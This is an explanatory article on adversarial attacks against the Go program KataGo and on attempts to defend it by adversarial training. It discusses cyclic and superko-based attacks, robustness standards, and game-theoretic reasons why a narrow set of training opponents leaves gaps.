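# Diversity of attacks in adversarial training for game-playing AI

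## What does it mean to train a game-playing AI against attacks?

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning system harder to defeat. Developers look for inputs that make the system fail, add them to its training data and train it again. In a game, those inputs are an opponent's moves, so researchers train a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the first, the victim. They then add games or positions from these matches to the victim's training data. This usually protects the victim against that adversary, but it may not protect it against a new one trained to beat it after its retraining is complete. Much may depend on how varied the attacks in the training data were.

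Most of the evidence comes from the board game Go and one program, KataGo. David Wu published it in 2019, and many professionals use it as a practice partner. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start in every game, and The Korea Times quoted him as unsure that he could do it consistently. But KataGo has also lost thousands of games to a program that beginners can beat.

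### How KataGo learns and picks a move

KataGo learns from games against copies of itself (self-play). Its neural network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning.

Before each move the program also searches. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the walk takes the move that leads to the position c with the highest value of

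V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average of the value head's estimates over the part of the tree that starts at c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, S counts the positions in a part of the tree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has barely examined. On the opponent's turns, the walk subtracts the second term and chooses the move with the lowest result, on the assumption that the opponent wants KataGo to lose. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position to the tree. The number of positions the program examines this way before a move is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. After the search, KataGo tends to choose the move with the largest part of the tree below it.

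The search usually improves on the policy head's first guess, so training pushes the policy head towards the outcome of the search. It pushes the value head towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then plays the next batch of games. Because both sides in those games use the same network, kinds of position that its play rarely leads to hardly appear in the training data.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond about 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The 2023 estimate relies on a chain of matches between different programs and assumes that rating differences add up along the chain, so the exact figure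 is uncertain. KataGo is well above both thresholds at the 4,096 visits common in the experiments.

### The rules of Go that the attacks turn on

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that it alone encloses.

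A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes, is permanently alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. Dead stones often stay on the board for a long time, since the opponent can remove them at any point. Calling a group dead is a prediction that holds only while the surrounding stones survive. When two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured, which rescues the other.

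Ko is a rule against endless repetition. After a player captures one stone, it forbids the opponent from immediately capturing the capturing stone if that would restore the earlier position. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates any earlier board position.

### A cyclic attack, move by move

In a cyclic attack, the victim forms a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team annotated a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

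White's moves are poor from the start. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, puts its own winning chances above 90 percent, and a strong human in its position would also expect to win. At move 20, White begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that KataGo leaves a number of White's moves there unanswered.

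At move 74, White starts to use the dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, White gradually closes in on Black's stones in the top left, which come to form the ring, an isolated group that loops round and connects to itself. The ring is in danger, but Black has obvious ways to save it until White plays move 189, and the expert thought that someone with a few months' experience might find them. The game continues for another 109 moves after that, but Black never recovers from the loss of the ring.

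In games of this kind, KataGo's value head typically estimates the victim's winning chances at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often the estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The attack is a plan rather than a memorised sequence, so a human can adapt it to the board and it can take a great many shapes. The same expert learned it from the adversary's game records and, without a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on the online server KGS. The expert won again after giving that bot nine stones at the start. The researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says an amateur could do the same, although the person who first documented it was an expert. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other top programs, including FineArt and Sai.

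### How researchers train an adversary

Wang and colleagues' adversary can only place stones or pass during a game, like any other player. It also has query access to the victim's network, meaning it can feed the network any position and read the outputs, but cannot inspect the weights, the internal numbers learned in training. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has this kind of access.

The adversary trains through victim-play. It plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

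The search also has to change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because it is playing itself. An adversary plays against a different network, so adversarial search queries the victim's network wherever the tree reaches a position with the victim to move, and draws the reply from the victim's policy head. This predicts a victim perfectly if it plays without search, but underestimates one that searches. Running the victim's whole search at each such position is more faithful but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the main experiments used the policy-head version, with 600 visits for the adversary.

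The adversary starts as a small network with random weights, so at first it would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a schedule of rising difficulty. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak version playing without search. Each time its win rate passed 50 percent, it moved on to a later version, through eleven versions in all. After it reached the 2022 network, the researchers raised the victim's visits in steps, from 2 to 4 to 8 and eventually to 131,072, and required a 75 percent win rate before each step.

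Their first adversary used a different attack from the cyclic one. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is a day of computing on one V100 graphics processor), it won 99.9 percent of its games. The researchers then manually added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. When they repeated the same training against the patched program, it produced the cyclic adversary. This is a small example of a difficulty for adversarial training, since fixing the mistake that one adversary exploits can leave a quite different one in place.

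The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against the 2022 network without the patch when KataGo did no search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At a million visits, the adversary won 82 percent of 50 games. At ten million, where KataGo may need more than an hour for one move, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, but even the low end is a high win rate against a program that strong.

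The adversary plays Go poorly, even though it beats KataGo, which beats everybody else. A novice on the research team beat it, and it played more than 2,300 games in a month on the KGS server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These results may understate its strength, because its search predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues guessed that a better model of humans would not have helped it much.

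### Average-case and worst-case strength

Average-case strength, which ratings and tournaments measure, is how well a player does against the opponents it ordinarily meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent that is worst for it, and game theorists quantify the shortfall as exploitability. Nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. An adversary that beats KataGo establishes a lower bound on its exploitability, but one that loses shows much less, because a longer training run or a different starting point might have produced one that wins.

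Adversarial training is meant to improve an AI's worst-case strength without reducing its average strength much. In the positional form, the victim starts some of its self-play games from board positions in which a known attack is under way, as KataGo has done since December 2022. In the iterated form, an adversary learns to beat the victim, the victim learns to beat that adversary, and this repeats for several rounds.

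Judging whether a defence has worked requires a standard for success. Never losing to any adversary would require perfect play, which is unattainable in Go. Tseng and colleagues proposed three weaker standards.

A program is human-robust if it makes no blunder that a human would have avoided. Suppose an observer who knows everything can stop the game at any point and hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if, at some point, that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better without hindsight. The observer is needed because a person who had to find the critical moment unaided would have to be stronger than the program in general. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky escapes, such as when a beginner captures stones that were already dead and removes a threat without noticing it. The standard is relative to a set of opponents, which for Go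 means those that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and query access to the program. Programs that lose to cyclic attacks fail this standard, since an amateur can defuse practically all of these attacks by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. That inner group has few liberties and no defense.

Training-compute robustness measures how much compute it takes to train a successful attack. For a victim that uses a fixed amount of compute per move, robustness at level p is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against it while using no more compute per move than the victim. This minimum is over all possible training methods, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound. At p = 50 percent, the compute used to train the victim is also an upper bound, because a copy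 of a program wins half its games against the original. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which is an upper bound on the compute needed for a 97 percent win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues put this at 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 10 percent, because the former estimated KataGo's training at about 15,900 GPU-days and the latter at about 21,700.

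The last standard, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more visits, and so more search, during the game. Tseng and colleagues called this definition more speculative than the others. They suggested comparing that rate with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. If they improve much more slowly against the adversary, search is not correcting the mistake. KataGo did poorly by this standard in the original results. Its visits rose about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million, but the adversary's win rate fell only from 97 to 72 percent. More search does correct some mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had gone wrong with 1,600 visits against an earlier and weaker cyclic adversary, and 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning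 move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary creates positions that require deeper search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

A defence can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. For instance, it might force attackers to use ten times as much compute but still let the program make a blunder that any club player would avoid.

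### What can vary in a set of attacks

The natural advice for training a victim against attacks is to show it a diverse set of them, but "diverse" can mean several things.

Attacks fall into different classes according to the kind of mistake they exploit. The pass trick and the cyclic attack belong to different classes, and a defence against one does not protect against the other. A third class is the gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues found against a later KataGo network. The victim needlessly gives away two stones, and the superko rule then blocks the recapture its move depended on.

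Attacks of the same class can vary. One cyclic adversary may build its ring in a corner and another on the side of the board. The ring can be compact or long, and the group inside it can be a few stones or a sprawling shape. Tseng and colleagues found that these differences look subtle to humans and matter little for correct play, because the remedy is the same.

A single variant can arise in many positions. The ring may have one liberty more or fewer, the players may have reached it by a different order of moves, or the stones on the far side of the board may be arranged differently. This variety is easy to produce. A Go board has eight symmetries, so rotating and reflecting one position can yield up to eight without adding a new variant. A training set can therefore hold thousands of positions and still represent only one or two variants of one class.

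Whether an attack is a variant or a new class is partly a matter of judgement. Partway through its training, the adversary of Wang and colleagues won by surrounding large groups that were about to run out of liberties, with many single stones in atari around them. The surrounded group sometimes formed a ring, but usually did not. These games could be classified as an early form of the cyclic attack or as a separate class, and the choice affects how many classes a defence is counted as covering.

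## Why does a narrow set of opponents leave a player exposed?

A player that has trained against only a few opponents can be vulnerable to others for two reasons. The strategy that does best against those few may be a bad one against somebody else, even if the player has learned it perfectly. Or the player may have learned the right answers to the positions in its training data without learning the rule that applies to other positions. In both cases, the player beats every attack it trained on and loses to the next one. But the remedies differ, and the first explanation fits Go less well than it might seem to.

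### The worst case over a few opponents

Suppose a defender plays strategy π and its opponent plays strategy σ, and let u(π, σ) be the defender's average payoff, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. An opponent that holds π to its lowest payoff is a best response to π, and that lowest payoff is the defender's worst case:

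w(π) = min u(π, σ), over all opponents σ

The value of the game, v, is the highest worst case that any strategy can achieve. The exploitability of π is how far it falls short of this:

e(π) = v − w(π)

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal strategy. If both players use optimal strategies, neither can gain by switching alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Some theorists call the sum of the two players' exploitability the duality gap, as Cui and Du (2022) do in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

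A developer can only test a defender against some limited set A of known attacks. The lowest payoff in that test obeys a simple bound:

min u(π, σ) over A ≥ min u(π, σ) over all opponents

A defender's worst result against a set A of known attacks is at least as good as its worst result against all possible opponents, because A is a subset of those opponents. Testing only on A therefore overestimates the defender's worst-case performance, unless A contains a best response to the defender, in which case the test measures it exactly.

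The test result is the player's lowest payoff against any attack in A, so adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. A larger set can therefore make the test more accurate, but some additions change nothing. A second copy of an attack does not change the minimum. Neither does an opponent that switches at random between attacks already in A, because the payoff against it is an average of the payoffs against those attacks, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. The number of attacks in a set is therefore a poor guide to how much the test can reveal.

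The bound applies to any set of attacks A, but it tends to overestimate the worst-case payoff more when A is also the training set, because training selects a π that does well against A. A newly trained adversary usually gives a better estimate, since its training searches for a low payoff against this particular π, though the true worst case may still be lower.

### Rock-paper-scissors without the scissors

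A defender plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its average payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors.

Now suppose the defender trains only against rock and paper. To maximize its worst-case result against these two, it should play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. It then expects +1/3 against either opponent, but −2/3 against scissors. The value of the game is 0, which any player can guarantee by playing each option a third of the time. When tested against rock and paper, the defender therefore scores 1/3 more than optimal play can guarantee, while its exploitability is 2/3.

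| Training opponents | Strategy learned | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rock and paper | Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| All three | One-third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defender's average payoffs against rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so if it averages +x against both rock and paper, it must average −2x against scissors. Even a perfect learner trained only against rock and paper would arrive at the same strategy, and more games against those two would not change it. To fix the weakness, the defender has to train against scissors, or against an opponent that plays like scissors.

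Training games against a narrow set of opponents don't show whether any strategies are missing. In rock-paper-scissors without scissors, paper looks like the better strategy. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that a strategy that appears dominated may always be part of a cycle that the observer has only partly seen. Without further assumptions about the game, results within a limited set of players provide little information about players outside it.

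### Chasing the latest opponent

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. In a transitive game, if one strategy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third, so all the strategies fit into a single ranking. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game non-transitive if any three strategies break this pattern.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between trainable players, such as neural networks, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and most games have some of both. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. Anything that helps against one opponent helps equally against all, so a narrow set of opponents does no harm. In the cyclic part, each player's results average out to zero over all opponents, so an improvement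 against some means worse results against others.

Ordinary self-play relies on the transitive part of a game, where a version that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock and always learns to beat its latest version moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Iterated adversarial training could cycle in the same way. If the adversary plays rock, the victim learns paper. The adversary then learns scissors, the victim rock, the adversary paper and the victim scissors, which leads the adversary back to rock. Each improves against its current opponent at every step, but neither makes overall progress.

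Keeping old opponents in training stops players from cycling through the same strategies. In fictitious play, an old procedure from game theory, each side trains against the average of everything the other has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, each side's average approaches one-third rock, one-third paper and one-third scissors. More elaborate methods build populations of opponents on the same principle.

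### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of opponents a player needs in a game with cycles depends on how strong the player already is. They compared a game to a spinning top standing on its point, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level of skill beat each other in cycles. Players who are trying to lose are at the narrow bottom. The shape is widest at middling skill, where many styles are possible and each has another that counters it. It narrows again towards the strongest play because there are fewer ways to play that well.

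"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests how the number of opponents affects learning in small games, including Go on a three-by-three board. For each game, the researchers sampled about 1,000 players by running standard search programs with different settings, and worked out who beat whom. They then simulated learning with a population of a fixed size, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies without steadily improving. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, learning almost always reached the strongest strategies. The paper explains this with a theorem about an idealised case, in which skill comes in layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. In that case, a population as large as the largest layer it still has to pass through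 will keep improving.

The middle of the top can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that full-sized Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player fills its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of them is supposed to win, and the designated loser resigns. These strategies are terrible and nobody would play them, but the construction shows that the rules of Go allow enormous cycles and that trying to cover them all would be hopeless.

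On this hypothesis, variety matters most at middling skill and less for strong programs, although the strongest players on the three-by-three board still needed some. KataGo is hard to fit into this account. A novice beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo, yet KataGo would certainly beat the novice. Taken literally, the layered model would put all three in the same layer. The paper's looser model allows such upsets, because it only requires a stronger group to beat a weaker group as a whole. But under that model, a program that is strong in ordinary play may still not have risen above the wide part of the spinning top. The experiments also probably missed strategies like the cyclic adversary's, since none of the sampled players had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues anticipated this risk. They noted that training algorithms can find very weak strategies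 that happen to beat the required opponent, and argued that cycles may trouble algorithms much more than they trouble humans.

### In Go, one strategy could answer everything

A player must randomise in rock-paper-scissors, because any predictable choice has a counter, but not in Go. Go has perfect information, meaning that the players take turns and both can see everything that has happened. With a rule against repetition, every game must end, so one could in principle work backwards from the final positions to find the best result that the player to move can force at each point. A player who always chose a move that preserves this result would get at least the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knew the player's strategy in advance.

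Cycles can exist among Go players only because they make mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that strategic cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, and Go has neither feature. Its rules also don't force a player who gains against one opponent to lose against another, as the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors do. Tseng and colleagues likewise see no fundamental trade-off in Go between playing well on average and being robust. For example, a program that learns to save a ring of stones in the corner need not get worse at saving one in the centre.

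The subset bound holds in Go, as in every game. A program can get a perfect result against the attacks in its training set and still lose to one outside it. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, though, Go has a right move for the defender to find, and the program loses because it has not learned that move.

### Why average loss neglects rare positions

KataGo's training is modelled on that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's value head predicts the result of a game from a position. Its error is (z − y)², where y is the prediction, between −1 and 1, and z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the average of this error over the positions in the data. If a kind of position makes up a fraction q of the data and has an average error of ε, it contributes only q · ε to the overall average.

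Suppose that one training position in 100,000 contains a ring in danger, and that the network is completely wrong about all of them. The largest possible error is 4, so these positions add 0.00004 to the average. Reducing the error on ordinary positions by just 0.0001 would lower the average more than correcting every one of these mistakes. An adversary looks for the worst mistake it can reach from an empty board, however rare the position is in the victim's training data, and steers every game towards it. The victim can then lose nearly every game because of a mistake that barely affected its average training error.

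The gap in the data can also sustain itself. If the value head rates a ring as safe, the search will find no advantage in attacking it, so neither side in self-play will try. Few games then end with the capture of a ring, and little in the data corrects the value head. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so that the program gets stuck with a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

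Smaller games provide more direct evidence. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred while AlphaZero-style programs trained on Connect Four and Pentago, another game of making lines. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, meaning that the n-th most common position occurred with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. This is largely due to the shape of a game tree. Every game includes the starting position, but with b choices at each move, there are about b^k positions after k moves, and each occurs in about one game in b^k. So a few positions are very common and a great many are very rare.

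The programs' evaluations in Connect Four, measured against the correct values from an exact solver, tended to be less accurate for rarer positions. These positions were easier, since they tended to come later in the game, with less left to calculate, and the solver needed far less time for them. The programs were worst at positions that were simple and rare. In Go, a ring of stones that any amateur would know how to save is also simple and rare. The networks in this study were small and the games much simpler than Go, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

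Neumann and Gros also describe a chess experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues changed how often positions appeared in training. A network trained on uniformly sampled positions solved puzzles better than one trained on positions sampled as often as they occur in human games. This suggests that frequency itself matters, rather than something else about the rare positions.

Good results can hide these weaknesses. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. With search, it soon played optimally, but its value head was badly wrong about many positions and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a winning position. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. The value head could also give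 different answers for a position and its mirror image, which suggests it had learned particular positions rather than the rules of the game. Search makes up for these mistakes in noughts and crosses because the game ends within a few moves. In Go, a ring can take more than a hundred moves to close, and search may not look far enough ahead to correct them.

### What the training data would have to cover

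Examples of good play by both sides are not enough to learn from. Cui and Du prove this with a game in which the defender chooses a₁ or a₂ and the opponent chooses b₁ or b₂. In the data, a₁ earns the defender 0.25 against b₁ and 0.5 against b₂, and a₂ earns 0.75 against b₂. The data don't include a₂ against b₁. If that payoff is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁, and if it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. Both pairs are in the data, so the learner has seen optimal play in either case, but it cannot tell which pair is optimal. No algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 from such data, however many plays the data include.

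In Go, a₂ could be a program's usual way of playing and b₁ an odd-looking attack that never comes up in self-play. The program has an excellent record with a₂, but it has never played a₂ against b₁, so that record doesn't show whether a₂ is safe.

Cui and Du show that the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other, and that this also holds in games where players take turns. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that a single learner with no opponent can find the best policy from data that cover only that policy. The requirement for games is still much weaker than covering every position, because it excludes positions that arise only when both players stray from good play. For a Go program, the relevant games are those in which it plays correctly and its opponent makes any moves at all, including ones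 that look foolish.

Copying an excellent player has the same difficulty. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that the number of recorded matches an imitator needs depends on how well those matches cover one player's deviations, and that in some games no number is enough. Its solution is to ask the expert what it would do in positions the recorded matches never reach. Adversarial training does something similar, since the attacks lead the victim into unfamiliar positions and it learns what to do there from its own search or the results of its games.

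These theorems assume a learner that has a fixed set of data and is not given the payoffs in advance. KataGo is given the rules and can generate more games as needed, so the theorems do not prove that it must fail. They also treat every position separately and do not account for a network's ability to generalise from one position to another. A Go program can train on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so it has to rely on generalisation for almost everything it does.

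People who try to solve games exactly run into the same gap. To prove a win, a program needs a winning answer to every possible move by the losing side, including very poor ones. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, explain that AlphaZero-style networks are often unreliable in such positions because self-play does not visit them, and cite a case in which adding two meaningless stones to a Go position was enough to upset the evaluation. They kept training their network on positions that came up during the proof, which cut the computing time on 16 openings of a seven-by-seven Go variant to about 24 percent of what the unchanged network needed. Their network could forget earlier positions, since it only had to be right about the part of the proof it was working on. A defended victim has to remain reliable on earlier positions too, because its opponent chooses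 which part of the game comes next.

### Different remedies

If the problem is strategic, the defender needs to train against opponents that represent every important way of playing, and to keep the old ones as new ones are added. It may also have to randomise its play. Once it has the right mixture, more examples of the same strategies don't help.

If the problem is a failure of learning, the defender needs examples that eliminate the wrong rules. A network that has seen endangered rings only in the top left corner can fit its data by learning either that rings are dangerous or that rings in the top left corner are dangerous. A ring on the right-hand side will separate the two rules, while more rings in the same corner will not. Variety helps because each new variant eliminates some of the wrong rules that fit the earlier ones. A network better suited to recognising rings or a search that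 reads further ahead could also work, but neither would help the defender in rock-paper-scissors.

Training on the missing positions helps with those positions. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero misjudged some contrived chess puzzles, including one by the physicist Roger Penrose. A version that played training games starting from the puzzles judged them correctly, so the original failure was at least partly due to the training data. But this version was tested on the same puzzles it trained on, so we can't tell from this result whether it learned something general or only those puzzles.

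Testing a defended victim against both old and new adversaries can tell the two problems apart. A victim that is cycling should start losing to old adversaries again as it adapts to the latest, whereas one that has failed to generalise should keep beating the old ones but lose to new variants. Tseng and colleagues found that defended Go programs held up against earlier adversaries but not against new ones, which mostly fits a failure to generalise.

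A real program, unlike an ideal one, can be trapped in a cycle of attacks even when the game's rules allow a safe strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues define the game between two networks so that it includes the networks' limitations. For example, a Go network might have room to recognise an endangered ring of stones in only one corner at a time. An adversary could move from corner to corner and the victim could follow it forever, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though the rules of Go allow a strategy that is safe in all four. In that case, keeping old attacks in the training data would expose the problem without solving it, and the victim would need a better network.

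Randomising might also help an imperfect Go program, though a perfect one wouldn't need it. Suppose one network loses only to attack X and another loses only to attack Y. If the defender secretly tosses a coin before each game to decide which network plays, an adversary that always uses the same attack wins only half the time. An adversary that could recognise the network from its early moves could choose its attack to match and win more often. Randomising also helps only if the networks have different weaknesses, but players have used cyclic attacks to beat several top Go programs.

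## What happened when KataGo was trained on known cyclic positions?

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in mid-December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published an early version of their work. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But over the next year and a half, researchers kept training new adversaries that beat the latest version of KataGo, and most of these still won by capturing a ring.

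### Starting games from rings in danger

Wu took positions in which the attack was under way from the cyclic adversary's training and testing games, and had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games from them. Rings rarely come under attack in ordinary self-play. When a game starts with the attack already under way, the capture is much closer, so the search is more likely to find it. Training on the results of these games and searches then corrects the network.

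Wu also spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand. Some showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, and others varied the number of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if the opponent can break it by capturing some of the stones around it, but in a ring those stones may also connect around the other side, which makes the eye real. These contrasts make it harder for the network to fit the data with a crude rule, such as treating every ring as in danger.

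At first, about 0.08 percent of self-play games started from these cyclic positions. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games, and wrote at the time that he did not know whether such a low rate would have any effect. As Go players online found other kinds of cyclic position, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Training on selected positions had already fixed a different weakness in KataGo. Early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. KataGo starts about 14 percent of its self-play games from special positions that seldom arise otherwise, including some from that opening. When Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program without them, it misplayed the Flying Dagger and lost a game to a professional. But the Flying Dagger always begins the same way, while cyclic attacks can take a great many shapes.

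### The original adversary stops winning

By May 2023, KataGo had trained with cyclic positions in its data for five months, or about 13 percent of the newest large network's training steps. The original adversary had won all 50 test games against the last network before the change when that network played with 200 visits. Against the May 2023 network, it won 5.9 percent of 2,000 games when KataGo did no search, none of 50 games at 32 visits, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

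Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original adversary, resuming its training instead of starting from random weights. It played against defended networks, first with 32 visits and eventually with 2,048. After 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 games, or 17.5 percent. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 7 to 33 percent.

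The new attack was still cyclic. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, the main visible change was that the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side, which a human player would hardly consider a new strategy. The adversary's win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97 percent at 4,096 visits to 56 percent, so it had adapted to its new victim rather than simply become a better attacker.

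The researchers stopped the fine-tuning because of a conference deadline, while the win rate still seemed to be rising, so 47 percent was probably not the limit. But each gain in win rate took more compute than it had against undefended networks. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute to be practical.

### Two attacks on the December 2023 network

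KataGo's training continued, so Tseng and colleagues could test this idea on a later network. They chose the strongest one from the end of 2023, which had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, judging by the amount of training data. They trained two adversaries against it, one that used a cyclic attack and one that did not.

The cyclic adversary was trained further from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The researchers called the new version the continuous-adversary because they kept switching its opponent to KataGo's newest network over several months. After 1,098 more GPU-days of training, it won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536 visits.

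*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes one of the adversary's wins at 65,536 visits. The adversary builds a large group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo has loosely surrounded it. Move 122 completes a distinctive pattern of cuts inside what will become the ring. KataGo then closes the ring while the adversary surrounds it from outside. At move 210, KataGo can still escape, for example by connecting its stones at the point where the adversary plays next. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the ring at move 217.

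The original adversary built its inner group in various shapes, but the continuous-adversary used almost the same shape every time. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the defence had removed many of the ways to attack KataGo reliably.

### The gift attack

The researchers started the other adversary from an early version of the original one that had not yet settled on cyclic attacks, hoping it would explore more widely. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The network needs only 64 visits for superhuman play.

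This gift-adversary exploits a mistake involving superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. It sets up a spot where KataGo has a single stone next to one of the adversary's dead groups. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, which leaves both open to capture.
2. The adversary plays one stone and captures the pair.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that one stone back. But this would leave its single stone on the board again, with everything else as it was before step 1, so superko forbids it.
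4. The adversary uses its next turn to secure the space, which gives its dead group the second eye it needs to live.

The ordinary ko rule would not prevent the recapture, because it only applies when each side captures one stone in turn. Even without superko, KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange, and a human would not offer the two stones.

In a sample game on the project website, KataGo estimates its winning chances at 98 percent by move 24. It first offers the adversary two stones at move 206, when capturing them would not yet save anything, and repeats the offer several times. At move 263, the adversary makes one eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would bring the adversary's whole group back to life. KataGo makes that offer at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but it repeats the mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

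KataGo's developer investigated the cause and reported the findings in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' LessWrong post summarizing their work. The network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever superko rule applies, even though its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. The developer's best guess was that the network has learned from those games that the shape is harmless, and treats it as harmless even in the one case where it isn't.

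The mistake that the gift attack exploits is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a ring. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, carried out the gift attack against KataGo with one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

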